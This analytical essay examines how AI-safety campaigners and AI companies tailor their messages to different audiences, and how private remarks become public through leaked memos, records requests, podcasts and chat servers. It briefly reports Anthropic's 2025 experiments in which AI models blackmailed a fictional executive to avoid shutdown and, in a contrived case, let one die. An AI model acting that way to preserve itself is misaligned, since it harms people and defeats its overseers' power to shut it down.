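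Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Scores for the messages about children varied least, so a campaigner could use any of them with some confidence. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, although the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality. A campaign could easily use these results to plan different messages for different groups.

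The paper was written for fellow campaigners. A footnote addresses readers in "the AI safety community" and suggests that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. The paper quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that many people "don't really have world models". It explains the public's interest in a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot by saying that such a story "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". Each of these lines is part of an attempt to understand why a warning has failed, but a parent who saw the last one in a screenshot would be unlikely to care about that context.

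This is close to Gruber's mistake. He was speaking to health economists about voters, and these authors were writing about people who didn't fear extinction for readers who already did. The readers they had in mind wouldn't have taken offence, but they posted the paper where anyone could read it. Ng's letter used none of these lines.

The paper explains that vivid examples make people overestimate how common an event is, then recommends stories that vividly illustrate present-day harms "regardless of how common they may be" to raise the importance of AI in politics. The most serious objection, which a critic could reasonably make, is that this advice exploits a bias the paper has just identified in the audience. The best defence is that a harm doesn't have to be common to deserve a law, since governments investigate every airliner crash although crashes are rare. That defence works if the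 campaign tells people that the harm is rare, or at least doesn't imply that it is common.

### Ng's test of consistency

Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. When someone argues against AI, he considers both the argument and whether the person's position is consistent or they are just promoting whatever will sway the public at that moment.

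Ng's test can be made stronger. Suppose a group wants governments to stop companies from training larger models. In 2023 it says that the models could kill everyone. By 2026 it has seen the polling and says that data centres use too much water. Then engineers find a way to cool data centres with hardly any water, and the group still wants training to stop because water was never its reason. The people who joined because of water have been helping with a project they might not have supported. Opponents who argued about water in good faith were wasting their time, since winning that argument could not have changed the group's position.

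Message testing is common in politics, and much of it is public. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* is an open guide for candidates that covers five problems with AI, including job losses and the effects on children, and suggests how to discuss them in ways that connect with voters. The AI Policy Institute devoted part of its June poll to the effect of wording, and Engagious released the results of focus groups it had divided by sex and ideology. Leading the Future, on the other side, runs separate operations for Democrats and Republicans. The usual defence of message testing is that everyone in politics does it, but that doesn't make it honest. Mitt Romney's campaign, for example, tested the phrase "over his head" on focus groups, which few people would consider candid.

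A better reply is that Ng treats a coalition as one person. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use may never have believed that AI could cause extinction, in which case they haven't changed their story. In *2023*, a review of that year for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt wrote that many people who signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training didn't think AI was an existential risk, but wanted to draw attention to other dangers. Weiss-Blatt meant this as a criticism, but it also shows that the movement had several motives before anybody told its members that extinction polled badly.

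Individuals can have several motives too. Ng writes that he finds AI warfare alarming, takes job losses seriously and, as a father, cares about children's welfare. He presumably would not want readers to doubt his sincerity just because he expresses these concerns in a letter supporting a federal law to override state regulation.

Consistency over time is a poor test of honesty for a movement, and only a moderately good one for a person. A better test is whether the stated reason supports the particular demand. Worries about water justify rules about where companies may build data centers and how they cool them, but not a limit on how capable a model may be. Worries about what chatbots do to children could justify independent testing before release and a duty to report incidents, and someone who fears extinction would want those rules too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* relies on this kind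 of overlap, in the hope that public pressure over everyday harms will produce structural measures against the larger ones. A supporter who learned about the campaigner's other motive would have little to complain about where the overlap is real, but Ng's suspicion is justified where it isn't.

### Jack Clark's talk to insiders

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley that attracts many people who worry about AI risk. He then published the talk as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) in his newsletter, which anyone can read. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid" and that AI systems were beginning to contribute code to the tools that would train their successors.

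David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, so Sacks was accusing the company of promoting fear to get laws that would hurt smaller competitors.

Davis and Jurgenson would call this a context collusion, because Clark merged the audiences himself. He told the conference that the best chance of success was to "tell far more people beyond these venues what we're worried about". Sacks read the same words that the conference heard, so the talk involved no contradiction between audiences and no concealment from either. Someone could accuse Clark of a different inconsistency, fearing a technology that his own company is racing to build. He discussed that openly, saying he was optimistic about how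 far the technology would go and about the chance of making it safe, although success wasn't certain.

Clark predicted in his talk that a crisis would come, and argued that AI companies should listen to the public and start sharing information before it did. He wanted insiders to spend less time persuading people of their own theories about cyberweapons or self-improving AI, and more time hearing from labour groups and religious leaders. But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". An opponent could present that line to people who hadn't heard the talk as a confession that Anthropic was hoping for a disaster.

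Clark also matched each fear to a measure that addresses it. He said people anxious about jobs should force companies to share economic data, people anxious about children should force companies to monitor their platforms for harm, and people anxious about misaligned systems should force companies to publish details about those systems. Nobody has to support a measure for someone else's reason. This is a good answer to Ng, although Clark gave it five months before Ng wrote.

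Anthropic's reply to Sacks was more tailored than the talk had been. About a week later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement that emphasised the company's work for the American government and its points of agreement with the Trump administration. The statement also defended the position that had annoyed Sacks, Anthropic's support for regulation in California.

There is no good evidence that the exchange changed many minds. Anthropic and Sacks already disagreed about whether states should be free to regulate AI, and he would probably have made the same accusation over something else. His attack brought the essay to people who had never heard of Clark's newsletter. Some of them probably agreed with Sacks, and others probably started to share Clark's worry about AI.

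### A stronger word in a title

The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) reported on a gathering in Berkeley hosted by the Frame Fellowship, a programme for creators. People who usually make videos about subjects such as romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice there on warning their viewers about rogue AI. One speaker was Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer who now campaigns about AI risk. A YouTuber at the event reportedly described changing "blackmail" to "murder" in a video title.

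The organisers evidently weren't hiding the event, since the newspaper's photograph is credited to Frame. The change of title is harder to defend. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down and, in a more contrived scenario, some of them let an executive die. The new title might count as a change of emphasis if the video covered both scenarios, but if it covered only the blackmail, "murder" was false for any audience. A creator could reply that everyone on YouTube chooses titles to attract clicks, but that is a weak excuse for someone whose message depends on viewers believing an alarming claim.

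Critics were already disputing the milder word, "blackmail". Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objected to a documentary scene in which Ladish says that the model had learned to blackmail "on its own". Weiss-Blatt pointed out that the researchers had put strong pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. The objection has some force, because a viewer who hears "on its own" won't imagine an experiment built to leave the model few other options. But Ladish was partly right, because nobody told the model to commit blackmail. An advocate who changes "blackmail" to "murder" for a better title gives up that defence.

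Within a day, Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reposted part of the article for a new audience, under a headline about whether social media would save us or "make the panic worse". The excerpt ended with a passage in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the "doomers" for a petrol bomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The original article included this passage but did not end with it.

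The attack on Altman's home on 10 April made old statements more useful to critics. In an article about the man she held responsible, Weiss-Blatt quoted his statement, posted months earlier in an online chat group run by PauseAI, that it was time "to actually act". An open chat group may feel private to its regular members, but anyone can join and copy what they say.

Deleting material doesn't stop opponents from using it. In late 2025 the protest group Stop AI expelled a co-founder who had assaulted another member. The group told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers and, after he disappeared, alerted the AI companies. John Sherman, the campaigner who had talked about taking "side roads" to reach people, removed a 2024 podcast episode in which the co-founder had said he was willing to die for the cause. Weiss-Blatt quoted the episode anyway and reported its removal. Sherman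 may just have wanted to stop promoting someone who had renounced nonviolence, which would be responsible, but to a hostile reader the removal looked like a cover-up. A short note explaining it might have helped.

### A town hall and its organisers

Humans First also campaigned in the open. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) announced the group's launch in one line, calling it "a new AI-safety social movement". The same update mentioned a large protest in London, a poster campaign against the use of AI in war, and a boycott of ChatGPT. A left-wing reader might have assumed that Humans First shared the politics of those campaigns.

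When the group held a town hall in Manhattan, news coverage also described its MAGA organisers, so a progressive who had come to talk about corporate power could learn from the news that some of them supported Donald Trump. The hypothetical advocate with the union and the veterans is in the same situation, except that here different messengers speak to each side.

Humans First was open about its coalition. It employs a "Head of Left Coalition", a title which implies that there is also a right. Its organisers can disagree about Trump and want the same rules for AI without contradicting each other. They would contradict each other if those on the right promised to leave regulation to the market while those on the left promised to break up the companies, but nothing in the coverage of the town hall suggests that they did. The group's reply is Alex McCoy's argument for its whole strategy, that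 people with different complaints face the same unaccountable investors and executives.

That reply will satisfy some progressives. Others may feel that working with Trump's supporters is wrong whatever the cause, and explaining the message won't help, because they object to the allies. There is no record of how many people stayed away for this reason, or of how many came because they liked the idea of an alliance. A group that intends to attract both sides can at least say so before people give it their time or their names.

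### A sentence about air strikes

The most lasting quotation in the debate comes from an article Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. He called for a worldwide halt to training large AI systems, which countries would enforce by tracking the specialised chips that training requires. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, governments should be willing to destroy the data centre by air strike.

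Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* soon simplified this to the idea that data centres should be bombed. At the end of 2023 Techdirt ran a quotation that combined the air strike with three other demands from the article, but left out both the agreement and the country that had refused to join it. In 2026 Weiss-Blatt quoted the words about a "rogue datacenter" accurately, but near the end of the same article referred to advocates for "bombing data centers", putting quotation marks around a phrase that Yudkowsky hadn't used in TIME.

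These versions leave out that Yudkowsky was proposing a treaty enforced by states, so a reader might not know whether he meant that or something very different, such as an activist with a petrol bomb. He replied at the time that he was talking about governments, and that a writer who proposes a law should admit that force stands behind it. The full article makes him look more lawful but also more alarming, because he also writes that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

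Yudkowsky didn't tailor his message to the readers of a mass-market magazine. He told them what he believed, including the part that would lose him support, so the passage isn't evidence of contradiction or concealment. The charge of concealment came later, when Weiss-Blatt complained that the documentary *The AI Doc* presented its gloomiest interviewees as reasonable experts and didn't mention the air strikes. The film also left out that Connor Leahy, another interviewee, had called for a 20-year pause. Viewers who are asked to trust someone's judgement about what to do would probably want to know what that person has proposed. The complaint is fair about the film, but less so about Yudkowsky and Leahy, who had published their proposals under their own names.

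Weiss-Blatt's example of Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, is weaker. In the film, Harris appears moved when the director hopes that AI might help with his father's cancer. In 2023, Harris had said on the conservative Glenn Beck's show that he would not accept an AI that could cure his mother's cancer if the world went extinct a year later. Weiss-Blatt describes this as an argument against looking to AI for help with cancer, but the two scenes seem to contradict each other only if Harris's condition is left out. He was rejecting a cure that came with the end of the world, and someone can do that while hoping for a cure that doesn't.

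Weiss-Blatt's criticism about a grant was stronger. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, gave Harris's organisation $500,000 for work that included "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The film places Harris between the pessimists and the optimists, but a viewer who knew about the grant might have placed him closer to the pessimists. The film should therefore have mentioned the grant, if the test is whether a missing fact would change the audience's mind.

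No survey has measured how the air-strike passage affected support for AI safety. It has given critics a convenient way to introduce Yudkowsky for more than three years, and it probably makes some politicians reluctant to appear with him. Bernie Sanders still met him in February 2026, although anyone preparing the senator for the meeting could have found the passage in seconds.

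## Private remarks about AI risk that became public

Anyone with a phone could have recorded either of the invented advocate's two speeches. People also discuss AI risk in staff channels, papers for officials, closed meetings and online chats, where they expect fewer readers and often choose their words less carefully. In the best-documented cases since 2023, outsiders learned of such remarks through a leaked memo, a records request, a podcast guest's secondhand account, a release planned by the hosts of a closed meeting, and a chat server that anyone could join.

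Only the meeting and the chat server involve advocacy groups. The other cases concern Anthropic and OpenAI, which warn about AI and also sell it. Readers of their private papers tend to look for a commercial motive behind the warnings, a motive that a protest group with nothing to sell wouldn't have. The company cases are still useful to campaigners, because memos and rumours get out in much the same way whatever their source.

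### A memo to more than 2,000 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over how the military could use Anthropic's AI models. The company would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The talks broke down on 27 February. President Trump announced that federal agencies would drop Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he was declaring the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day.

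Within hours Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to his staff, apparently on the workplace chat service Slack, according to Fortune (2026). His message was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*, quotes the harshest parts, in which Amodei called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" and its chief executive Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He also called OpenAI's employees "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons", and accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump". The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on 4 March.

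A message sent to 2,000 people is hard to keep private. If each recipient independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it to a journalist, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but a leak can be likely even if the writer trusts every colleague.

The insults did the most harm among people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic. Nolan reports a backlash from several of them, and critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. Nothing Nolan quotes conflicts with Anthropic's public position on weapons or surveillance. The memo, like Mitt Romney's recording, was embarrassing mainly because it showed contempt for people whose support would have helped.

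Amodei responded the day after publication in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He apologised for the memo's tone, said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and called it out of date after six days. He also said that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor asked anyone else to. He did not withdraw any specific claim about Altman, so readers had to guess which parts he still believed. He explained that he had written the memo in haste on a difficult day, but people who think unguarded remarks are more sincere may find it more convincing than the apology. OpenAI later acknowledged that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated some of the terms, which lends some support to Amodei's criticism of the deal but not to the charge of lying.

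Amodei's apology had to satisfy both the Pentagon and OpenAI's staff, and it displeased a different audience. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had much more in common with the Department of War than it had differences. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* treated this as grovelling to an administration that had just tried to ruin the company, and some people who had admired Anthropic for standing firm presumably agreed.

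Nobody disputes that the memo was genuine, but its effect is unclear. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026), it jeopardized the negotiations. However, Hegseth had announced the designation five days before the leak, and the Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic the day The Information published. Amodei said the two sides had been having productive conversations, but Emil Michael, an undersecretary of war, said there was no active negotiation. If Michael was right, the memo may have done little harm to the talks.

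### OpenAI's papers on the European AI Act

Records requests can make private remarks public without anyone betraying a confidence. Many governments must release certain documents on request, including letters from companies and notes of meetings. Perrigo (2023) used such requests to get documents from the European Commission for the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

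In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals, repeatedly calling for global regulation. The Commission's papers concerned the AI Act, a European law, then still under negotiation, that imposes strict duties such as transparency and human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June 2022. According to an official's note of the meeting, they worried that general-purpose systems, which people can use for almost anything, would count as high-risk by default.

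That September, in a seven-page paper sent to officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company also opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It wanted milder treatment for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check. It also asked for freedom to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment, a request that a safety campaigner might well support.

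The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither the amendment nor the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to reduce the burden on companies that build such systems, so the papers can't show how much difference OpenAI made.

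OpenAI did not deny any of this. A spokesperson told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for the paper, that the Act had changed a lot since, and that the company still supported the Act's aims. OpenAI wrote the paper about eight months before Altman's tour, which helps its case somewhat. Wanting licences for the most powerful systems also does not strictly contradict wanting light duties for GPT-3. Altman had also criticised the Act publicly. He told reporters in London in May 2023 that he had many criticisms of it and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, although he soon withdrew the threat.

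Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made the better objection that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, then refused when anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum. People who heard Altman call for regulation would surely have wanted to know that his company had asked for less of it in the most comprehensive AI law in the world, so the public message concealed something important, even though each statement could be defended separately.

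TIME published OpenAI's paper in full, so readers could check Perrigo's account against it. They could not check the account of the June 2022 meeting in the same way, because the evidence is an official's summary and the memory of an anonymous Commission source, who recalled that OpenAI seemed afraid of "overregulation". An advocate who briefs an official may also find that the only surviving record of the briefing is the official's understanding of it.

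No private memo from the campaign against AI regulation seems to have leaked with comparable results. The nearest recent embarrassment was over a donation. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, relays a New York Times report that Greg Brockman was backing away from Leading the Future after intense criticism. The super PAC had said that Brockman and his wife would give $50 million, so critics didn't need a leak to find out. Opponents of regulation may have avoided leaked memos because they are more careful about what they write down, or just luckier, rather than because they are more candid in private.

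### A quotation with no recording

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast whose hosts include David Sacks, by then a former adviser to Trump. Baker said that "multiple people I trust" had told him that Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker took this as evidence that Amodei wanted Anthropic and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called the idea hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture he had made against Jack Clark in 2025.

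Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything of the kind. Sasha de Marigny, its chief communications officer, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Another employee, Sholto Douglas, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*. Baker thanked Douglas "for setting the record straight", but added that the larger issue was that several very serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some variation of the remark and believed it.

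A claim like this is hard to rebut because it contains so little to check. Baker gave no date, place or occasion, and did not name the people who had told him. Unlike Romney, who could ask for the full recording, Amodei had nothing to request, and a transcript of one dinner would prove only that he hadn't said it there. De Marigny and Douglas can't have been present at every conversation Amodei has had, so their denials mainly show that the remark would surprise people who know him.

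Having several sources also helps less than it seems. Suppose one guest misheard a joke of Amodei's and repeated it to four friends, each of whom told Baker. Baker could then truthfully say that four people he trusted had told him the same thing, although all four were repeating one mistake. Listeners couldn't tell whether the four had each heard Amodei say it on separate occasions, and Baker may not be able to either.

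Amodei responded to the belief behind the alleged remark. In a long post on X, he wrote that AI does tend to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, but that this is very different from saying only one or a few companies will exist. Denying the remark itself would have been risky, because he would have had to vouch for years of casual conversation, and one recording of a similar joke would have made him look like a liar. Sacks then pointed out, correctly, that Amodei had not directly addressed what Baker said, though Amodei had rejected the view that made the alleged remark alarming.

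The story also got simpler as people repeated it. The notes for a later episode of the podcast *This Week In AI* say that, according to Baker, Anthropic's leadership "privately believes" it could become the only private company in the world. This version leaves out the unnamed intermediaries and turns one man's supposed remark into a belief held by the whole leadership. The notes then consider what follows if a company thinks it is "destined" to be the last one, a much stronger word than "might".

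Nobody has produced evidence that Amodei said it, and it can't be disproved, so the quotation deserves very little weight. Many listeners will give it more, since the experiments on retracted accusations suggest that a claim lingers when it fits what people already suspect. Baker's other complaint, that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, was about statements Amodei had made openly, so anyone could judge it without knowing what he says in private.

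### The closed meeting in New Orleans

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans to discuss AI. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it or who attended.

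The public learned of the meeting on 4 March, when the institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration and The Verge published an account by a reporter who had interviewed several people involved. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) dates the meeting to early January, but the heading of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gives 26 to 28 January. The signatories included Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the American Federation of Teachers; and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the document.

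A leak in January could have been awkward, because members of a teachers' union might have read that their leaders were secretly working with Bannon, and his audience that he was secretly working with them. By March the organisers had a text that both sides had signed, and the participants could explain the alliance themselves. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, told Nguyen that her members' worries about children would put more pressure on legislators if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined in. She had helped draft the document but missed the meeting.

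The organisers also had a respectable reason for meeting in private. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said that corporate interests tend to dominate AI conferences, so the institute invited nobody from the industry. She thought the group had agreed unusually quickly without the companies or the public watching. In the survey experiment on secret diplomacy, people were more tolerant of secrecy when it made an agreement more likely, which fits this meeting fairly well.

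The release seems to have worked, at least among potential supporters. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), named some of the individual endorsers and mentioned over 100 others. By December the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 people and 313 organisations. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that had backed the declaration, was not put off by the word "secret" and reposted the opening of Nguyen's article under its original headline. However, the number of signatures can't show how many people stayed away because of who else had signed.

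The information was less tightly controlled than the ground rules suggest. Nguyen reported that the attendee list was private, but a public event page gave the names and biographies of dozens of people from both left and right. A listing doesn't prove that someone attended, and a person who had declined the invitation might have had to explain being listed. Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, an account written for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes most of the sessions without naming speakers, as the rule requires, but attributes the opening remarks to Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, who may have agreed to be named.

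These disclosures were harmless mainly because the private remarks matched the public ones. According to Richardson, Aguirre told the closed meeting that companies were in a "race to replace" people, a phrase the institute also used in its announcement and in the declaration. Publishing a prepared text probably helped, but it would not have helped much if someone had then reported that Aguirre told the guests something else.

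A critic could make a stronger case about who wrote the text. The event page credits the preamble to the Future of Life Institute, and the final declaration uses the same wording, but Hardin describes a document written in several workshops. The discrepancy is modest because the workshops may have produced the principles, and the signatories could read everything before they signed. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement about workers. The Future of Life Institute's more controversial aim was also in the text, where one of the first principles calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A union that signed because of jobs could see that it was also endorsing this ban.

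Publishing a declaration doesn't settle suspicions about its backers' other activities. In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, ran *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown in AI development through a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research bodies and advocacy groups. Campaigns normally plan ahead and work with allies, so coordination alone isn't evidence of deceit. The charge would be serious if the groups had pretended they were unconnected and had reached the same view independently.

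A coalition can also fall apart when its messages are public. Humans First brought Trump supporters and opponents together in a church hall in March, but rebranded exactly a month later as a group of "grassroots conservatives" in favour of an "America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. A progressive who had accepted the alliance in March had reason to feel misled in April, although nothing had leaked.

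### Posts on PauseAI's chat server

After the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house on 10 April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Reporters and critics soon found that he had posted in the protest group PauseAI's forum on Discord, a chat service. The forum was open to the public, so nobody had to leak the posts.

Some commentators described the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home as a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI disputed this in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), which condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said that he had joined its Discord server about two years earlier, had posted 34 messages and had no other role in the group. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly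 called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Discord banned him, citing his behaviour outside the platform.

PauseAI could cite numbers in its reply because it had the messages, whereas Anthropic had no such records when it denied Baker's story. PauseAI had published the reply by 12 April, two days after the attack. But its records also confirmed that the man had spent two years on its server, and a reader who already distrusted the group could consider only that fact.

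Much of the disagreement was about what counts as belonging to a movement. PauseAI meant that he had never volunteered, organised or spoken for it. A critic could reply that people who regularly talk in a group's forum are part of its community even if they have no official role. Both descriptions are reasonable, but "activist" suggests he was acting for the group, and there is no evidence of that. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Stop AI, a separate group, also faced questions and said he had never been a member.

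KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs," a reference to the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. This was his most alarming known remark before the attack, and he made it outside PauseAI's server. Few people would hold the podcast responsible, but PauseAI was easier to blame because it campaigns against AI companies, and he allegedly attacked an executive of one.

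PauseAI had not given its forum a different message from its public one, and it had not written the words in question. Repeating the official message to every audience therefore wouldn't have prevented the association, although moderators who respond visibly to an ambiguous post would give the group a better answer if the post came up later.

An organisation has more control over its employees, and more responsibility for them. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, Transformer reports. Clips had surfaced from a podcast on which Sherman said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public, once it understood the danger, would reasonably want to shut the work down. The center could show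 its disapproval by ending his employment, which PauseAI could not do with the man on its server because he had never worked there.

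## Which channels are most exposed

The clips that ended John Sherman's job at the Center for AI Safety came from a podcast that anyone could play. The papers that embarrassed OpenAI in Brussels came from the European Commission's files, and a reporter had to ask for them. Four questions help to compare such different channels: whether a record of the message exists, who can get it, how easily somebody can cut out a part that seems to make sense on its own, and how far the message differs from what the speaker says elsewhere.

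Exposure, the likelihood that a message reaches a hostile audience, depends on what record exists, who can access it and how easily it can be excerpted. The harm the message does there depends largely on how much it differs from the speaker's other statements. Exposure and harm are worth estimating separately. In a hypothetical case, one podcast appearance in ten produces a hostile clip that loses a campaign 1,000 supporters, while one private briefing in a hundred leaks and loses it 20,000. The average loss is then 100 supporters per podcast appearance and 200 per briefing, so a campaigner who chose briefings because they leak less often would lose more supporters on average.

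### Podcasts

Podcast guests knowingly speak on a public recording. Many shows also publish video and a transcript, so an opponent can search hundreds of hours of conversation for "bomb" or "shut down". Jonathan Gruber's remark about voters was online for thirteen months before it was noticed. An opponent can now use a language model to find the worst lines in all of a speaker's transcripts within minutes, so delays that long are probably becoming less common.

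A long interview also helps the opponent, who can clip the most damaging thirty seconds and leave out the host's question. At 150 words a minute, a guest who talks for 90 minutes says about 13,500 words, and a thirty-second clip contains only 75 of them.

But guests know that anyone can listen, which should discourage them from telling one show the opposite of what they told another. Sherman's words about burning down laboratories would have alarmed most audiences, including friendly ones, so the problem wasn't that they were tailored to one audience. The full episode also lets supporters show what came before a clip, though the experiments on refuted accusations suggest this would undo only part of the damage.

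### Private briefings and records laws

Even an unrecorded closed briefing usually leaves written records, such as the slides the visitor sent beforehand, a follow-up email and an official's notes. Someone may also record the conversation, since most American states let participants do so without telling the others. Even in Florida, which generally requires everyone's consent, Scott Prouty secretly filmed Mitt Romney.

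The Chatham House Rule gives less protection than people often assume. Leaving out names works fairly well for a gathering of 90 people, such as the New Orleans meeting, but it does little when a single organisation briefs four Senate aides, because anyone who knows about the appointment can work out who was speaking. The rule is also only a promise between participants, so it doesn't release an official from a legal duty to hand over notes.

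Whether outsiders can demand a document depends on who received it. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so a journalist can use it to request a memo that an advocate sent to the Department of Commerce, but not the same memo from a senator's office. If the senator's aide forwards the memo to the department, the journalist may be able to get the department's copy. The act exempts trade secrets, some confidential business information and much of an agency's internal deliberation, but an outside group's attempt to persuade officials may not fall under any of these exemptions. State laws vary, and some exempt legislators' records partly or completely. If an advocate gives the same slides to a governor's office, a state legislator and a congressional aide, the public might be able to obtain them from only one of the three.

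An emailed memo is as easy to screenshot as a social media post. If a briefing is only spoken, outsiders get somebody's paraphrase, which the speaker may be unable to disprove, as Dario Amodei found with a remark Gavin Baker attributed to him.

Speakers probably also stray furthest from their public message in briefings, because they expect nobody else to hear. OpenAI's lobbying did harm because the company asked for lighter rules than its chief executive's speeches implied. The New Orleans meeting did little harm because its organisers said much the same things in private and in public. A leak can also embarrass the official, who may then avoid the group. This is a guess, but for a campaign that depends on three or four legislators, losing access to one could matter more than the opinion of thousands of strangers.

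### What ad libraries show and omit

An ad library is a public archive of the political or issue ads a platform has carried. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, anyone can search all the ads currently running on Facebook and Instagram. For ads about social issues, elections or politics, Meta also names the funder, gives figures for spending and reach, and keeps the ad in the library for seven years. Meta's *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021) says that the spending figures are ranges and that users can see the demographics of the people an ad reached.

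A critic can therefore learn that an ad reached mostly older women, but not necessarily that the advertiser targeted them. Meta keeps advertisers' targeting choices in a separate dataset, open only to researchers it has approved. *Threads*, an assessment by the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, reports that the public library lacks complete targeting criteria, detailed spending and engagement figures. A critic can use the library to prove that a group ran two conflicting ads, but usually has to infer from the wording and from who saw them that the group meant them for different people.

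Google's archive is harder to browse. Google's *Ads transparency* tells users to search by the name of an advertiser or website, so someone who has never heard of American Mission, Leading the Future's vehicle for Republicans, won't find its ads by typing "MAGA". Google's political category is also narrower. Its *Political content* policy defines an American election ad as one that features a candidate, an officeholder, a party or a measure that has qualified for the ballot, so an ad that calls for AI safety standards and names nobody doesn't count. Such an ad also leaves the archive sooner. PPC Land's *Google adds political ads to Transparency Center* reports that Google keeps political ads for up to seven years but other ads for only 365 days.

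Google also limits how precisely advertisers can target election ads. They can target by location, age and gender, and by the subject of a page or video. A campaign that wants to reach conservatives therefore has to choose conservative districts or videos that conservatives watch, so some progressives will see the ad too.

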